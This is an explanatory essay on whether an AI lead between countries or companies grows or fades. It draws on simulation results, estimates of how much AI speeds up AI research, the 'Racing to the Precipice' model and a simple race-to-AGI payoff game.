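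A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When capital adjusted quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 62% of those with a 24-month head start. The share of runs in which the gap tended to close stayed near 20% regardless of the head start, because in this model, as in the simple one, the first lead affects the size of the later gap but not whether it grows.

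Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive $\lambda_x$. Another 80 depended on the hardware loop and only two on the development flywheel, partly because an economy that uses more and more AI soon runs short of chips.

The 51% depends heavily on the range for $\lambda_x$. Every value between −0.30 and 0.50 was equally likely, so about 62.5% of the runs, or some 2,500, assumed an intelligence explosion. Nearly four-fifths of those reached the hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only about 5% did. For someone who believes that technology gaps shrink by themselves, the model's estimate is therefore about 5%.

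The upper end of the range is itself a rough guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a rate of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast. The report then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying:

$$0.25\times0.5\times(4-1)\times1.4\approx0.53$$

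If only a tenth survived, the result would be 0.21. Followers have recently matched leading models within months, which suggests the surviving share could be small.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and building. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

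| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, medium strength | 1% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well against the slower loops because it weakens several of their links at once. It comes too late against an intelligence explosion, though when the follower acted much earlier, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps. The figures for the case without an explosion come from only about 80 runs. The model also leaves out how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could enforce such restrictions, and how the rival would respond.

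Sytsma's model also assumes that each AI worker can replace human workers in every task at a fixed rate, so a shortage of human workers never limits the economy. When Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix, a decisive advantage remains possible, but the size and timing of the gap change. The model further assumes that the systems always do what their operators want and that the strength of each loop never changes. Sytsma notes that if copying became faster as the gap widened, the gap would be very large but limited instead of growing endlessly.

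An AI company has its own versions of these loops. Its revenue buys chips, and its customers' use of a model produces training data. But customers can switch to a competitor far more easily than a country can replace its economy, and researchers can leave for a rival. Both should make $d$ larger for a company than for a country. A company would therefore need stronger feedback to keep a lead growing, and the most likely source is AI that does AI research.

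### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It found no sustained twofold acceleration.

This is less surprising given that if 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but people can remain the bottleneck long after AI has taken over a large share of the work.

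Gains on single tasks are much larger. Nine copies of Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97% of the target performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later.

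Labs are using these systems more. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which OpenAI's daily spending on coding agents for its median researcher rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that the real gain in productivity is unclear. Spending and the amount of code written are both poor measures of research progress.

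METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work, then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the same task. According to The Decoder, AI agents have so far made only small contributions.

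*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that quickly picks the low-hanging apples, while a person still has to pick the higher ones. A large gain in an agent's first week may therefore be a poor predictor of gains in its second year.

### When the loop would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or more computing power. Three effects form the loop. Extra research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds research effort. Multiplying the three strengths gives the strength of the whole loop, and progress accelerates by itself if

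$$r\times a\times c>1$$

The number $r$ is the return to research. The efficiency of algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the team sets $r$ at 1. The number $c$ is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. It is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. The last number, $a$, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

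To estimate $a$, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the older model's time found no clear benefit to engineers. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also notes that a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The same calculation gives these strengths for the loop:

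| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 1.0 |

A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can make progress much faster, but it can't keep accelerating it. At a strength of 0.56, each improvement leads to 0.56 of a further improvement, which leads to 0.56² more, and so on. The sum is $1/(1-0.56)$, so total progress is about 2.3 times what outside growth in people and chips would bring alone.

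An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the strength of the loop would now be 1.13, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues have no data to settle this, though they think the feedback has been growing stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their estimates very loose and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

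Even a loop that passed the threshold could later weaken. Suppose training has two steps that need equal computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computation falls from 100 units to 55, which makes training about 1.8 times as efficient, and further progress on that step can't make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes many. The search for the transformer's successor may therefore benefit from AI later than other research does.

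Computing power could be another limit. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. More AI researchers would need more chips to test their ideas, and some algorithms help only in very large runs. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, so money may not always remove this limit.

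The team also suggests that AI could move past these limits if a system good only at narrow optimisation discovered an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating itself while in use. Critics of language models are looking for a similar kind of learner. If one lab's AI found such an algorithm first, that single discovery could turn a weak loop into a strong one.

### Faster progress and a wider gap

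Acceleration alone doesn't lengthen a lead, because rivals have AI researchers too. A follower that stays four months behind will go through the same acceleration four months later.

But the same four-month lead would mean a larger difference in ability if progress sped up. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month lead equals 4.7 points. If progress became three times as fast, it would equal 14. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies could then become large differences in power.

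Whether a four-month lead would stay at four months is harder to predict, because better AI helps followers copy as well as leaders invent. A leader could keep its best research systems to itself, leaving rivals with only weaker ones. It would give up some revenue, but it would raise $f$ and lower $d$. Evidence from 2026 shows no sign that any lab's lead is growing in this way, though outsiders would notice such a strategy late.

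### How rivals' responses make a lead dangerous

Rivals that fear a growing lead may take more risks to prevent it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper about teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 and 1. A higher $s$ slows the team down, but $s$ is also the probability that the team avoids disaster if it wins.

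Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. The rival can win only by choosing a safety level below $s-\Delta$. Let $e$ be the enmity between them, where 0 means that a team doesn't mind losing and 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster. If a safe victory is worth 1, the rival expects $(1-e)s$ from letting the leader win and almost $s-\Delta$ from overtaking. It will overtake if

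$$s-\Delta>(1-e)s\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader therefore chooses a safety level no higher than $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and accepts a 50% chance of disaster. If copying cuts its lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 83%. Fast copying makes it harder for one team to dominate but, in this model, makes the race more dangerous. The paper also found that the danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other.

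In the model, the winner takes everything, however narrow its lead. If leads fade quickly, winning is worth less. RAND has also modeled the race to AGI as a game, and an example with invented numbers shows why it matters so much how long a lead lasts.

Suppose two countries can each race or hold back, and that AGI is worth 20 in total. A disaster leaves both with nothing. Its probability is 10% if neither races, 30% if one does and 50% if both do. A lasting lead gives the winner all 20, while a fading lead gives it 12 and the loser 8. If both make the same choice, each has an equal chance of winning. The table shows each country's expected payoff.

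| The other country | Lasting lead: race | Lasting lead: hold back | Fading lead: race | Fading lead: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 14 | 9 | 8.4 | 9 |
| Races | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5.6 |

If a lead lasts, racing is better whatever the other side does. Both sides therefore race and get 5 each, although they would have got 9 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If a lead fades, holding back is always better, even though the risk of disaster is the same. Governments will decide based on what they believe about leads, so a false belief that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead forever could cause a dangerous race for a small prize.

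Sytsma's result about timing adds to the danger. A follower has the best chance of stopping a growing lead if it acts early, but at that point it can't tell whether the lead will grow or fade. It might restrict trade, or even attack data centres, over a gap that copying would have closed within a year.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the AI race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

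In the example above, such a policy would increase what the loser keeps. A country that expected to keep 8 after losing would have much less reason to race, or to strike first, than one that expected to keep nothing. But a country would have to build these defences before it knew what the leader's systems could do. If AI abilities improved much faster than factories could produce the equipment to counter them, a few months' lead might still be enough to defeat a well-prepared rival.
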